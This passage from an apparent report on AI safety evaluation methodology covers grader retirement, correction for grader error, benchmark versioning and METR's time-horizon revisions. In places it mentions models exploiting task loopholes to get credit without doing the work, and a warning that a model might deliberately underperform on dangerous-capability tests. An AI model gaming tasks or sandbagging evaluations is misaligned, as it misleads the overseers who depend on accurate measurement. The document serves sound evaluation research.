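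At least one widely available safety test, the Inspect Evals version of StrongREJECT, has used GPT-4o as its default grader. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* documentation listed the default grader as "openai/gpt-4o", an alias rather than a dated snapshot. OpenAI didn't announce the shutdown until October, so the documentation didn't list a successor.

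SpeechMap used the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as its grader but has switched to Grok-4.1-fast, a model from xAI, mainly to save money. MentalBench and CounselBench each used, alongside other graders, one of the four models being shut down. Nobody seems to have counted how many other tests depend on the four. Failure First, a small research project, believes that teams without a purpose-built grader usually choose GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which is plausible. A team can search its configuration files and old logs for the four names to check whether it is affected.

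StrongREJECT's scoring formula makes it sensitive to a change of grader. For each of 324 forbidden requests, the grader decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer was, each on a five-point scale. The score is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 3.5. If a new grader gives the same two ratings but treats a disclaimer at the start as a refusal, the score is 0.

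The command that started a run doesn't always show which grader the run used. Inspect lets the user name a grader in the test's own settings or assign a model to a general "grader" role. According to UK AISI, a model named directly takes priority over one assigned to the role. On 12 February 2026, Inspect Evals fixed a fault in StrongREJECT so that it uses the grader role, as intended, when the test's own grader setting is empty. Two runs with the same command, one before the fix and one after it, may therefore have had different graders. Readers can check the run log to see which grader each run used. Inspect can also stop with an error if nobody has assigned a grader, so that a run doesn't use one that nobody chose.

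Such changes are hard to spot from the package's version number, because Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a correction to a scorer as a patch, the smallest kind of release. A sample entry in the policy labels the StrongREJECT fix "v2-B", but the test's own changelog records it as 1.0.1, so the fix is easier to find by date.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

A grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The flagged answers are therefore a mixture of harmful answers that the grader caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

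observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are harmful, a true rate of 10%. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 flags 90 of the harmful answers and 18 of the 900 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 10.8%. A second grader, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, flags 80 harmful answers and 9 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 8.9%. If a team switched from the first grader to the second, the measured rate would fall by 1.9 percentage points even though the model hadn't changed.

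If the team knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the first grader, this gives (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.088 / 0.88, or 10%. For the second, it gives (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.079 / 0.79, also 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

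The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates are estimated, and those estimates have to come from human labels. If 20 of the labelled answers are harmful and the grader catches 18, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90, with a standard error of almost 0.07. The true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 0.77 to 1.00, which would put the corrected rate between 9.0% and 11.7%. An accurate false-positive rate matters even more when harmful answers are rare. If the true rate is 1%, the first grader flags about 2.9% of answers, and roughly two thirds of those flags are mistakes. A team that estimated the false-positive rate as 0.03 instead of 0.02 would calculate a true rate slightly below zero.

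A poor grader makes the estimate of the true rate unstable. The formula divides by the difference between the grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so the smaller that difference is, the more it magnifies any sampling error in the observed rate. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, the error becomes five times as large. If the two rates are equal, the grader flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

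The most serious problem for comparisons over time is that a grader's error rates can differ between models. A newer model may write long, careful answers that discuss a dangerous subject without giving usable help, and a grader may flag more of these by mistake. Suppose the first grader's false-positive rate is 0.02 for the old model but 0.06 for the new one. If both models have a true rate of 10%, the new one's observed rate is 14.4%. Correcting it with the old model's error rates gives 14.1%, so the new model looks much less safe than the old one even though their true rates are the same.

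The grader's sensitivity can also differ between models. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and evaluators then used it to grade the resulting models. The toxic text that Perspective missed stayed in the data, so these models probably produce more of the kind of toxicity that Perspective can't detect. To correct for this, a team needs human labels for answers from each model it wants to compare.

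The formula also assumes a yes-or-no verdict. StrongREJECT's scale and SpeechMap's several categories would need a table of how often each true category receives each verdict. The "true" category is only the one the human labellers chose, so if they defined harm more strictly for the new answers than for the old ones, the corrected result would still include that difference.

### Replacing a grader before it closes

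OpenAI's advice to validate a recreated grader is easiest to follow while the old grader is still running, because both can then grade the same answers.

1. Keep the raw answers, with the requests, the grader's instructions and its full replies. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish what their models wrote, along with the scores and the date of grading, so that others can regrade the text.

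2. Choose a set of stored answers and grade it with both graders, using the same instructions. It should cover several models and include plenty of borderline answers. SpeechMap chose 400 answers, 100 from each of its result categories. It added 100 compliant answers to the requests that models most often refused, to find out whether a new grader's own filter would block them. Run the old grader over the set twice as well, since it may disagree with itself on some answers.

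3. Have at least two people label a sample without seeing either grader's verdicts. Use their labels to estimate both graders' error rates, separately for each model where there are enough answers.

4. Report where the graders disagree, by category of request, by type of verdict and by model. A single agreement figure can hide a large difference in one category.

5. Regrade the old answers with the new grader, and publish the new scores beside the old ones. AISI provides a command in Inspect that regrades answers from a stored log.

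In the third step, labeling only the answers on which the graders disagree would not reveal the mistakes they share. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, suppose both graders flag 79, the old one alone flags 29, the new one alone flags 10 and neither flags the other 882. People who label the 39 disputed answers might find that the old grader was right about 20 and the new one about 19. They would learn that the graders are about equally accurate on disputed answers, but if five of the 882 unflagged answers were harmful, they would not discover that both graders had missed them.

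Labelling a random sample of the undisputed answers fills that gap only roughly. A sample of 200 from the 882 would contain about one of the five missed answers, but could easily contain none or three. The team's estimate of the old grader's sensitivity would be 0.95 with none and 0.83 with three. A team that needs a precise figure has to label more answers or deliberately include more requests that usually produce harm.

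SpeechMap's switch followed most of these steps. On its test set, most candidate graders agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of the answers. SpeechMap then reviewed 60 answers on which several candidates disagreed with GPT-4o, and corrected some of the reference verdicts. As SpeechMap expected, this made every candidate look more accurate, because the corrections moved the reference towards the candidates' shared view. The review could not have revealed mistakes that GPT-4o and the candidates had in common.

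SpeechMap then regraded its whole collection of 569,000 answers from 269 models, and about 5% of the verdicts changed. Agreement was higher than on the 400-answer test set, partly because "evasive" answers, the hardest category to judge, made up only about 7% of the collection, compared with a quarter of the test set.

| Verdict by GPT-4o | Verdict by Grok-4.1-fast | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
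| Complied | Evasive | 11,095 |
| Evasive | Complied | 9,637 |
| Evasive | Refused | 4,796 |
| Refused | Evasive | 4,229 |
| Refused | Complied | 742 |
| Complied | Refused | 107 |

The changes almost cancelled out in the total, with the overall compliance rate falling only from 63.8% to 63.6%, but the rates for some individual models changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8%. The new grader seemed more likely to count a messy answer from an older or smaller model as compliance, and many of the models whose rates fell the most already had low compliance rates.

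SpeechMap judged these shifts too small to affect its purpose of following trends. That is reasonable for the overall average. But if it had graded only new models with Grok, a successor to Haiku 4.5 that behaved identically would have appeared to comply six points less often. Because SpeechMap regraded everything and kept the old verdicts, users can compare models under either grader. At SpeechMap's reported $0.66 per model, regrading all 269 models would cost less than $180.

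### Hosted graders and graders that a team can keep

An open-weight grader has published weights, so a team can store a copy and run it on its own machines. No provider can retire that copy or silently update it. The team still has to record the serving software and numerical precision. Sprigler and colleagues ran their open models on one to four graphics processors and reported the software version.

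A grader that a team can keep using unchanged isn't necessarily a good one. Sprigler and colleagues had the hosted Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.3 grade the same models with the same instructions. The two largely agreed on which models were better overall. But Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged as many as 26% of one model's answers for unlicensed medical advice, while Llama 3.3 flagged no more than 1% for any model. Without human labels, we can't tell which grader was more accurate. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the gap, since Llama 3.3 flagged 7% of that same model's answers when it used CounselBench's wording. Even so, a grader that flags almost nothing is no use for tracking that kind of advice over time.

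Small graders trained for one job are cheaper to run. StrongREJECT has one, based on Google's open Gemma 2B model. According to Failure First, it was trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, so it has also learned that model's mistakes. These mistakes matter less for a comparison over time than for a single score, provided that they are about equally common for both models being compared.

SpeechMap decided against open-weight graders. It found that the quality of companies hosting open models was unreliable, and that starting up its own processor for each new model would cost too much. In its experiments, small classifiers couldn't tell whether a model had really done what the user asked. SpeechMap also expects commercial models to stay available for a long time. GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot will have lasted almost 26 months, long enough for many projects but not for a five-year safety trend.

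Hosted graders can also refuse to grade. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect has a separate setting for graders that refuse, and uses gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement, as the example. Refusals are likely to affect the most harmful answers, and StrongREJECT skips any answer without a valid verdict. Suppose 32 of its 324 answers deserve a score of 4 and the rest deserve 0, for an average of about 0.40. If the grader refuses to judge 12 of those 32, the average falls to about 0.26, and the model appears about a third safer.

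A team that uses a hosted grader can at least detect when the grader changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM regrade a fixed control set of texts each time they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should regrade all earlier models and mark or remove any they can't regrade.

There is also a case for letting a grader change. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective as slurs and coded language evolved, and object mainly to the lack of version numbers. A grader from 2023 may miss harmful answers written in a style that nobody used then, and it may miss more of them the longer a team keeps it.

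Using both kinds of grader is probably safest. A team can take its main score from the best hosted grader available and also grade every run with a stored open-weight model. Suppose the main score falls from 11% to 7% in the month the team replaces its hosted grader, while the score from the open-weight grader stays at 9%. The new hosted grader is then the first thing to suspect, and the team can test this by using it to regrade the old answers.

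## Repeating old runs or linking two series

When the checks show that something differed between two runs, the evaluator has to find out how much of the gap in scores it explains. If only the grader changed, regrading the stored answers is enough. If the test itself changed, someone usually has to run a model again. The first step is to establish whether that kind of change affects scores.

### Version numbers in Inspect Evals

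Inspect Evals gives each of its more than 200 tests a version such as 3-A, where the number is the comparability version. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, changes that raise this number include new data, reworded prompts, different scoring logic, and bug fixes that affect results.

The letter tracks changes to how users start the test. If a contributor renames a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens", 3-D becomes 3-E because old commands stop working. The number stays at 3 because the scores don't change. Adding an option that older versions lack also raises the letter. One change can raise both the number and the letter, and neither goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but never 2-A.

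The version number goes up by one whether a change corrects one faulty item or replaces the whole dataset. Tests in the same evaluation also get new versions together. FORTRESS, for example, has one test with adversarial requests and another with benign ones, so a fix to the first can raise the version number of the second. An auditor who sees two different version numbers has to read the changelog before drawing any conclusion.

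If two logs share the same comparability version, their results are comparable only as far as the test's own code goes. This is weaker evidence than Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* suggests when it tells users that such results are comparable. The comparability version stays the same when a provider redirects a grader's alias, the harness changes its default length limit, or a library update alters the prompts. Inspect's logs record the versions of the harness and the test package separately, so an evaluator can at least compare those in a few seconds.

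The scheme took effect on 18 February 2026. Before then, tests had version strings such as "2.0.1", which don't distinguish changes in scores from changes in commands. For an older run, the evaluator has to compare the code.

### MLE-Bench before and after a longer time limit

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains the scheme with MLE-Bench, which tests models on building machine-learning systems for past data-science competitions. In the example, a user tests GPT-4o with version 3, upgrades the package, and tests GPT-5 with version 4. GPT-4o makes a valid submission in 0.909 of the competitions (standard error 0.061), and GPT-5 does so in 0.955 (standard error 0.044). Inspect Evals calls these numbers illustrative. They match 20 and 21 valid submissions out of 22, a difference of one.

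The changelog for version 4, dated 26 February 2026, lists a longer time limit of six minutes per item. With more time, a model can finish work it would previously have had to abandon, so the longer limit could explain some or all of GPT-5's advantage.

But it isn't clear that there is any advantage to explain. The standard error of the gap combines the errors of both scores:

standard error of the gap = √(0.061² + 0.044²) = 0.075

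The gap is 0.046, or about 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in more than half of such comparisons. Inspect Evals advises users in one place to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, and in others to use one standard error. The stricter rule is better, and users should apply it to the standard error of the gap, which makes the threshold 0.15. GPT-5 could not have reached that threshold here, because even a perfect score would have been only 0.091 above GPT-4o's.

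MLE-Bench also records how often a model's work would have won a medal in the original competition. In a second example, Inspect Evals runs GPT-4o with both versions, and the share of valid submissions stays at 0.909 while the medal rate rises from 0.182 to 0.318, which would be four and seven medals out of 22. Inspect Evals attributes the rise to the longer time limit. That is plausible, but the rise is only about one standard error. Even if GPT-4o kept its four old medals and won three more, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. If the effect is real, a version change can raise one score by 14 percentage points without changing another score from the same run.

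### Freezing and backfilling

Inspect Evals shows how to repair the MLE-Bench comparison by backfilling or freezing. Backfilling means rerunning GPT-4o on version 4, where it scores 0.920 and the gap to GPT-5 shrinks from 0.046 to 0.035. Freezing means running GPT-5 on version 3, where it scores 0.940 and the gap is 0.031. The standard errors of these gaps are 0.074 and 0.093, so neither comparison shows a difference between the models.

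Backfilling needs little explanation because the current version is the one that everybody installs. Freezing takes more steps:

1. Read the comparability version in the old run log. If a published release of the package has that version, install it.
2. If no release has it, find the next version in the test's changelog, which links to the change that introduced it. The code just before that change is the version to install. To freeze MLE-Bench at 3-A, a user looks for the commit that introduced 4-B and takes the one before it.
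3. Install the package from that commit, along with the libraries from the time of the old run.
4. Load the test, print its version and confirm that it matches the old log. Then run the new model.

Backfilling adds work each time the comparability version goes up. Suppose a team tracks twelve models and adds four a year. With a frozen test, it evaluates four models a year, however often the maintainers release a new version. With backfilling, it also re-evaluates the original twelve each time the comparability version goes up. The extra work matters most for tests in which models use tools to complete long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Repeating that for twelve models, one after another, would take three to six months. A team with less time could backfill only the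 models it most needs to compare.

The old model's retirement date is a known deadline for backfilling. A team about to change its test should therefore check the retirement notices first and run any model due to be retired on the new version while that model is still available.

Freezing a test can become impossible without warning. A dataset's owner may delete it, a provider may retire the grader, or a new model may not support a setting that the old test needs. For example, MLE-Bench version 3-A skips a whale-call detection competition because its data are unavailable, so a newcomer can't run the earlier version in full. Freezing also stops being useful when models get too good for the test. If the last three models scored 97%, 98% and 98%, running a fourth on the same version will reveal very little.

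### Whether to correct a flawed test

Maintainers could avoid much of this work by leaving a published test unchanged, even after someone finds mistakes in it. Suppose a scoring bug marks 12 correct answers wrong for every model on a 400-item test. Every score is three percentage points too low, but the differences between models are right. Fixing the bug makes new scores more accurate, but they are no longer directly comparable with those of retired models. Someone who only wants to know whether models are getting more dangerous would be better served by the uncorrected test.

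Corrections can also introduce bias. Reviewers tend to notice a faulty item when a strong new model fails it, and they look less closely at items the model passed. They will then find more errors that lowered the newest model's score than errors that raised it, so each round of corrections will raise that score relative to those of older models. A company whose model has just crossed a danger threshold also has a strong incentive to search the test for mistakes. If the company committed in advance to a test it can't alter, readers don't have to judge whether that search was fair.

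The argument for correcting a test is that some flaws affect some models more than others. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model easily get credit without doing the work. Strong models are more likely than weak ones to find these loopholes. Suppose 20 of 400 tasks have a loophole, and the old model exploits two of them while the new one exploits 18. Cheating then raises the new model's score by four percentage points more than the old model's. This error in the comparison can grow with each new model even if the test stays the same.

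A safety decision may also depend on the level of a score rather than its history. Suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If a bug causes a true score of 22% to be recorded as 19%, the company will release the model without that security. Keeping the bug so that new scores remain comparable with old ones would not prevent this.

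The argument for correction is stronger, at least for safety tests, because nobody can know in advance that a flaw will affect the next model as it affected the last. To address the objections about bias, reviewers can examine a random sample of passes as well as failures, and decide what counts as a fault before they see which models would gain. The maintainers can also run several current models on both versions of the benchmark before they drop the old one. This takes a few extra runs and lets later users connect the two series.

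### Linking with an anchor model

Suppose a team uses 400 short hacking exercises to measure how well models can attack computers. An old model solved 40% of them. The team then changes the time limit and the tools, and a new model solves 50%. The team can't backfill by running the old model under the new conditions, because that model has been retired. It also can't freeze the old conditions, because the old tools don't work with the new model.

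The same anchor model solved 30% of the exercises before the change and 36% after it, so the new conditions apparently made the test easier.

The simplest way to link the two series is to assume that the change added the same number of points to every model's score. The retired model would then have scored 40 + 6 = 46% under the new conditions, and the new model's gain would be 50 − 46 = 4 points instead of the raw difference of 10.

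The team could instead assume that the change multiplied every model's odds of success by the same factor, which adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds and is called a constant shift in log-odds. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so the anchor's odds rose from 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 to 0.36/0.64 = 0.563, a factor of 1.3125. The retired model's odds were 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying them by 1.3125 gives 0.875, or a score of 46.7%, which makes the gain 3.3 points.

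The two methods nearly agree here because all the scores are in the middle of the range. They can differ greatly near the ends. If the retired model had solved only 2% of the exercises, the additive method would adjust its score to 8% and the log-odds method to 2.6%. If it had solved 97%, the additive method would give an impossible 103%, and the log-odds method 97.7%.

The choice should depend on what changed. If 24 exercises were broken for everyone and every model now solves them, each score rises by exactly six points and the additive method is right. A longer time limit probably helps most on exercises that a model could almost finish within the old limit. A model that solved nearly all or nearly none of the exercises has few of those, so the log-odds method is more sensible for that change.

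Either estimate is much less certain than the raw gap. The additive one combines four scores, and the sampling error of each contributes to the total:

standard error = √( (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 400 ) = 0.048

The standard error of the gain is 4.8 percentage points if the four runs are independent, which gives a 95% interval from about −5.5 to 13.5 points. The team can't rule out that the new model is slightly worse than the old one, or that it is ten points better. If the team had ignored the change in conditions, the standard error would have been 3.5 points and the ten-point gain would have looked convincing.

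### Using several anchors and the same items

The calculation assumes that the new conditions affect all models alike, but a single anchor isn't enough to test this. If the new tools suit the anchor better than they suit the retired model, the retired model's adjusted score will be too high, and the error won't be visible in the scores.

Using several anchors can expose the problem. With 400 exercises and independent runs, each anchor's shift has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If three anchors' scores rise by 5, 6 and 7 points, the shifts agree as closely as could be expected, and averaging them reduces the standard error of the final estimate from 4.8 points with one anchor to 4.0. More anchors can't bring it below 3.5, because the retired and new models still have only one run each.

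If the three anchors change by −4, 6 and 16 points, the average is still 6, but chance would very rarely produce such a wide spread, so the conditions evidently affect models differently. The new model would be 14 points better than the retired model if the retired model had responded like the first anchor, but 6 points worse if it had responded like the third. The team should report this full range.

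Even close agreement among the anchors doesn't prove that the retired model would have behaved as they did. The best anchors are similar to the retired model in age, provider and score. Including one that resembles the new model also helps. If a longer time limit mainly benefits models that reason at length, older anchors that answer immediately will show little of the effect.

The estimate becomes more precise if the team uses the same exercises throughout and compares the results exercise by exercise, as Miller recommends. The anchor solved 120 exercises under the old conditions and 144 under the new. If it solved 34 that it had previously failed and failed 10 that it had previously solved, the shift is still six points, but its standard error is 1.6 points, about half what it was with independent samples. If the new model solved 80 exercises that the retired model failed, and failed 40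 that the retired model solved, the standard error of the raw ten-point gap falls from 3.5 points to 2.7.

If those two differences vary independently, the linked gain of four points has a standard error of 3.1. The gain still isn't distinguishable from zero, but a test with about 1,000 exercises could detect a gain of that size. With independent samples, the team would need about 2,300 exercises. The team should calculate the standard error directly. For each exercise, it subtracts the retired model's result from the new model's, then subtracts the anchor's change on the same exercise. The average of these figures is the gain, and their spread gives the standard error.

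A team can link two series only through exercises that appear in both versions of the benchmark. If a revision replaces half the exercises, the team can link the series through the other half, but the result describes only the kind of exercise that the revision kept.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR faced these problems in January 2026, when it revised one of the most widely cited measurements in AI. Its time horizon describes how long a task a model can handle, in terms of the time a human expert would need. METR estimates this time for each task and then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

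probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR measures capability, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and prioritizes models whose results it needs to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

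For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and only 102 of the original tasks stayed the same. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 because the best models had started to succeed at most of the old ones. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. At the same time, it moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to the UK institute's Inspect.

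METR then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that gives a model its tools. An early GPT-4 and o1-preview were about to become unavailable, so METR ran the new tasks on them in the old harness.

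| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model had not changed. The additional long tasks made the estimate much more precise, narrowing its 95% interval from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes.

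METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, which tests the assumption that new software affects all models alike.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

If METR had used only one of these models as an anchor to adjust a retired model's old horizon of 100 minutes, the adjusted horizon would have been 83 minutes with o3 and 134 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

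Some of this variation is noise. When METR compared each model's results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were probably somewhat sensitive to the harness's prompts and tools. But on the new set of tasks, o3 scored 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so its earlier advantage in Vivaria had disappeared. METR attributes most of the changes between the two versions of its series to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. The figures for Opus 4.5 are consistent with this, since the new harness lowered its horizon from 289 to 270 minutes and the new tasks then raised it to 320.

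### What the revision did to the trend

METR's best-known result is the doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon of the leading models doubles. Among the models METR reran, the revision lowered the estimates for the oldest and raised those for the newest, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in a year from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

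The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined their old ones to the new series unadjusted. If re-estimating those models would have lowered their time horizons, as it did GPT-4's, the trend since 2019 would be steeper too.

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which is still within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR notes that this interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and many of the tasks were the same both times. The shift is therefore larger than the interval makes it look. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It accepts this change because it considers the new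 suite better.

Anyone who compares a doubling time from 2025 with one from 2026 has to allow for this. Someone who saw 165 days in one report and 131 in the next could easily conclude that AI progress had sped up, when METR had mostly changed how it measured existing models.

A statistical re-analysis from October 2026 may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a small drop in success rate can greatly shorten a model's horizon if it lies in that range, as it did for both versions of GPT-4. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Linking two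 series by changing every horizon by the same percentage would therefore probably adjust some models far too much and others too little.

### The March 2026 correction

Five weeks after the revision, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. METR (2026) explains that the program that fitted the curves penalized steep ones, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. A curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length, so the model's horizon was overestimated. For weak models, the horizon was underestimated.

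METR fixed the mistake on 3 March. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could correct it by refitting the curves to existing results. This required no new runs, so it was possible even for retired models.

The correction made the trend slightly less steep, since it lowered the newest points most. METR didn't give a new doubling time with its explanation, but the January figures allow an estimate. In those figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, about 6.5 doublings. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, that becomes about 6.2 doublings over the same period, which makes the doubling time roughly 5% longer. The new tasks had shortened the doubling time by 21%. Anyone comparing one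 model's January figure with another's April figure still has to check for the correction, because it may account for all of a 20% difference between neighbouring models.

Doubling times can stay accurate despite large errors, as long as the errors affect all models in the same proportion. If people need only half as long for every task as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the trend line moves down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make it underestimate the length of those tasks in particular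 and could also change the doubling time.

The estimates for the strongest models also depend on very few tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from having so few tasks.

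In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May it has labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

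Longer tasks would let the benchmark measure more capable models, but they would also make the new version harder to link to the old one, because older models would fail nearly all the new tasks and the newest models already pass nearly all the old ones. A score close to 0% on one version or close to 100% on the other gives almost no information about how the two correspond. METR would need models with middling scores on both versions, and would have to run them on the new tasks before their providers retire them.

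## Which kinds of safety findings carry over

When an evaluator can neither repeat an old run nor link it to a new one, the old result may still be useful, depending on the kind of finding. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. What an evaluation measured doesn't change with time, but as companies replace their models and filters, the measurement supports fewer claims about the systems people are using now. Some kinds of finding lose their value much faster than others.

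### Dangerous capabilities

If a model solved a difficult hacking exercise in March, later changes to the harness or interface do not alter the fact that it could solve it then. An evaluator relying on that result only needs to confirm from the transcript that the success was genuine, because the model may have found the answer somewhere or exploited a fault in the scoring.

A failure is weaker evidence because it shows only that the model didn't solve the exercise with particular tools, one way of prompting and a limited number of attempts. The number of attempts varies between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers test for dangerous capabilities. For one kind of hacking exercise, one developer reported "pass@30", which counts an exercise as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds, and another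 reported pass@12.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 46% with 12 attempts and 79% with 30. Someone who compared an old single-attempt result with a new pass@30 result could therefore report a huge rise in capability for a model that hadn't changed. Even 30 failures in a row don't show that a model can't solve an exercise, because a model that succeeds on 9% of attempts will fail 30 times in a row about 6% of the time. A real attacker may be able to try hundreds of times.

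Weak prompting can also cause a model to fail a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes a test of whether that model could judge how often to take a harmful action without being caught. Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited", meaning the test had probably not brought out its best performance, so it had less confidence in the result.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned a model could temporarily lower its performance on a dangerous-capability test, either on human instructions or by its own choice. This is a bigger worry for new models than for old ones, since a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it.

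If an older model succeeded at a task and a newer one fails, that is poor evidence that models have become less dangerous, and the harness is the first thing to check. If the older model failed and the newer one succeeds, the newer model may be more capable or may only have had better tools. If an anchor model from the old period also succeeds with the new tools, the tools explain at least part of the change.

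Evaluators can make a reassuring result last longer by stating the conditions under which it holds. Readers can then tell when it stops applying, which they can't do with a score alone. METR concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models operating outside human control. When it later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found no risk-critical change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to. It also estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend, so it could extend its earlier conclusion to the new model.

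Conclusions about whether a model crosses a danger threshold need another check, because a company can change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A model with the same test results could be below the old threshold and above the new one, or the reverse.

Some of these conclusions hardly depend on test scores. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February 2026. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that the model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. A later evaluator could survey the staff again but couldn't reproduce the February survey, because the staff would have different work and different expectations of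 AI.

### Refusals and harmful answers

A refusal rate goes out of date quickly because it depends on the provider's filters and the grader as well as the model. The individual answers stay useful for longer. If a log from 2025 contains usable instructions for a crime, the system provided them, and anyone can reread the answer and judge it by today's standard. But the 360 refusals in the same log don't show that the system would refuse those requests now, or that it would have refused them then if they had been worded differently.

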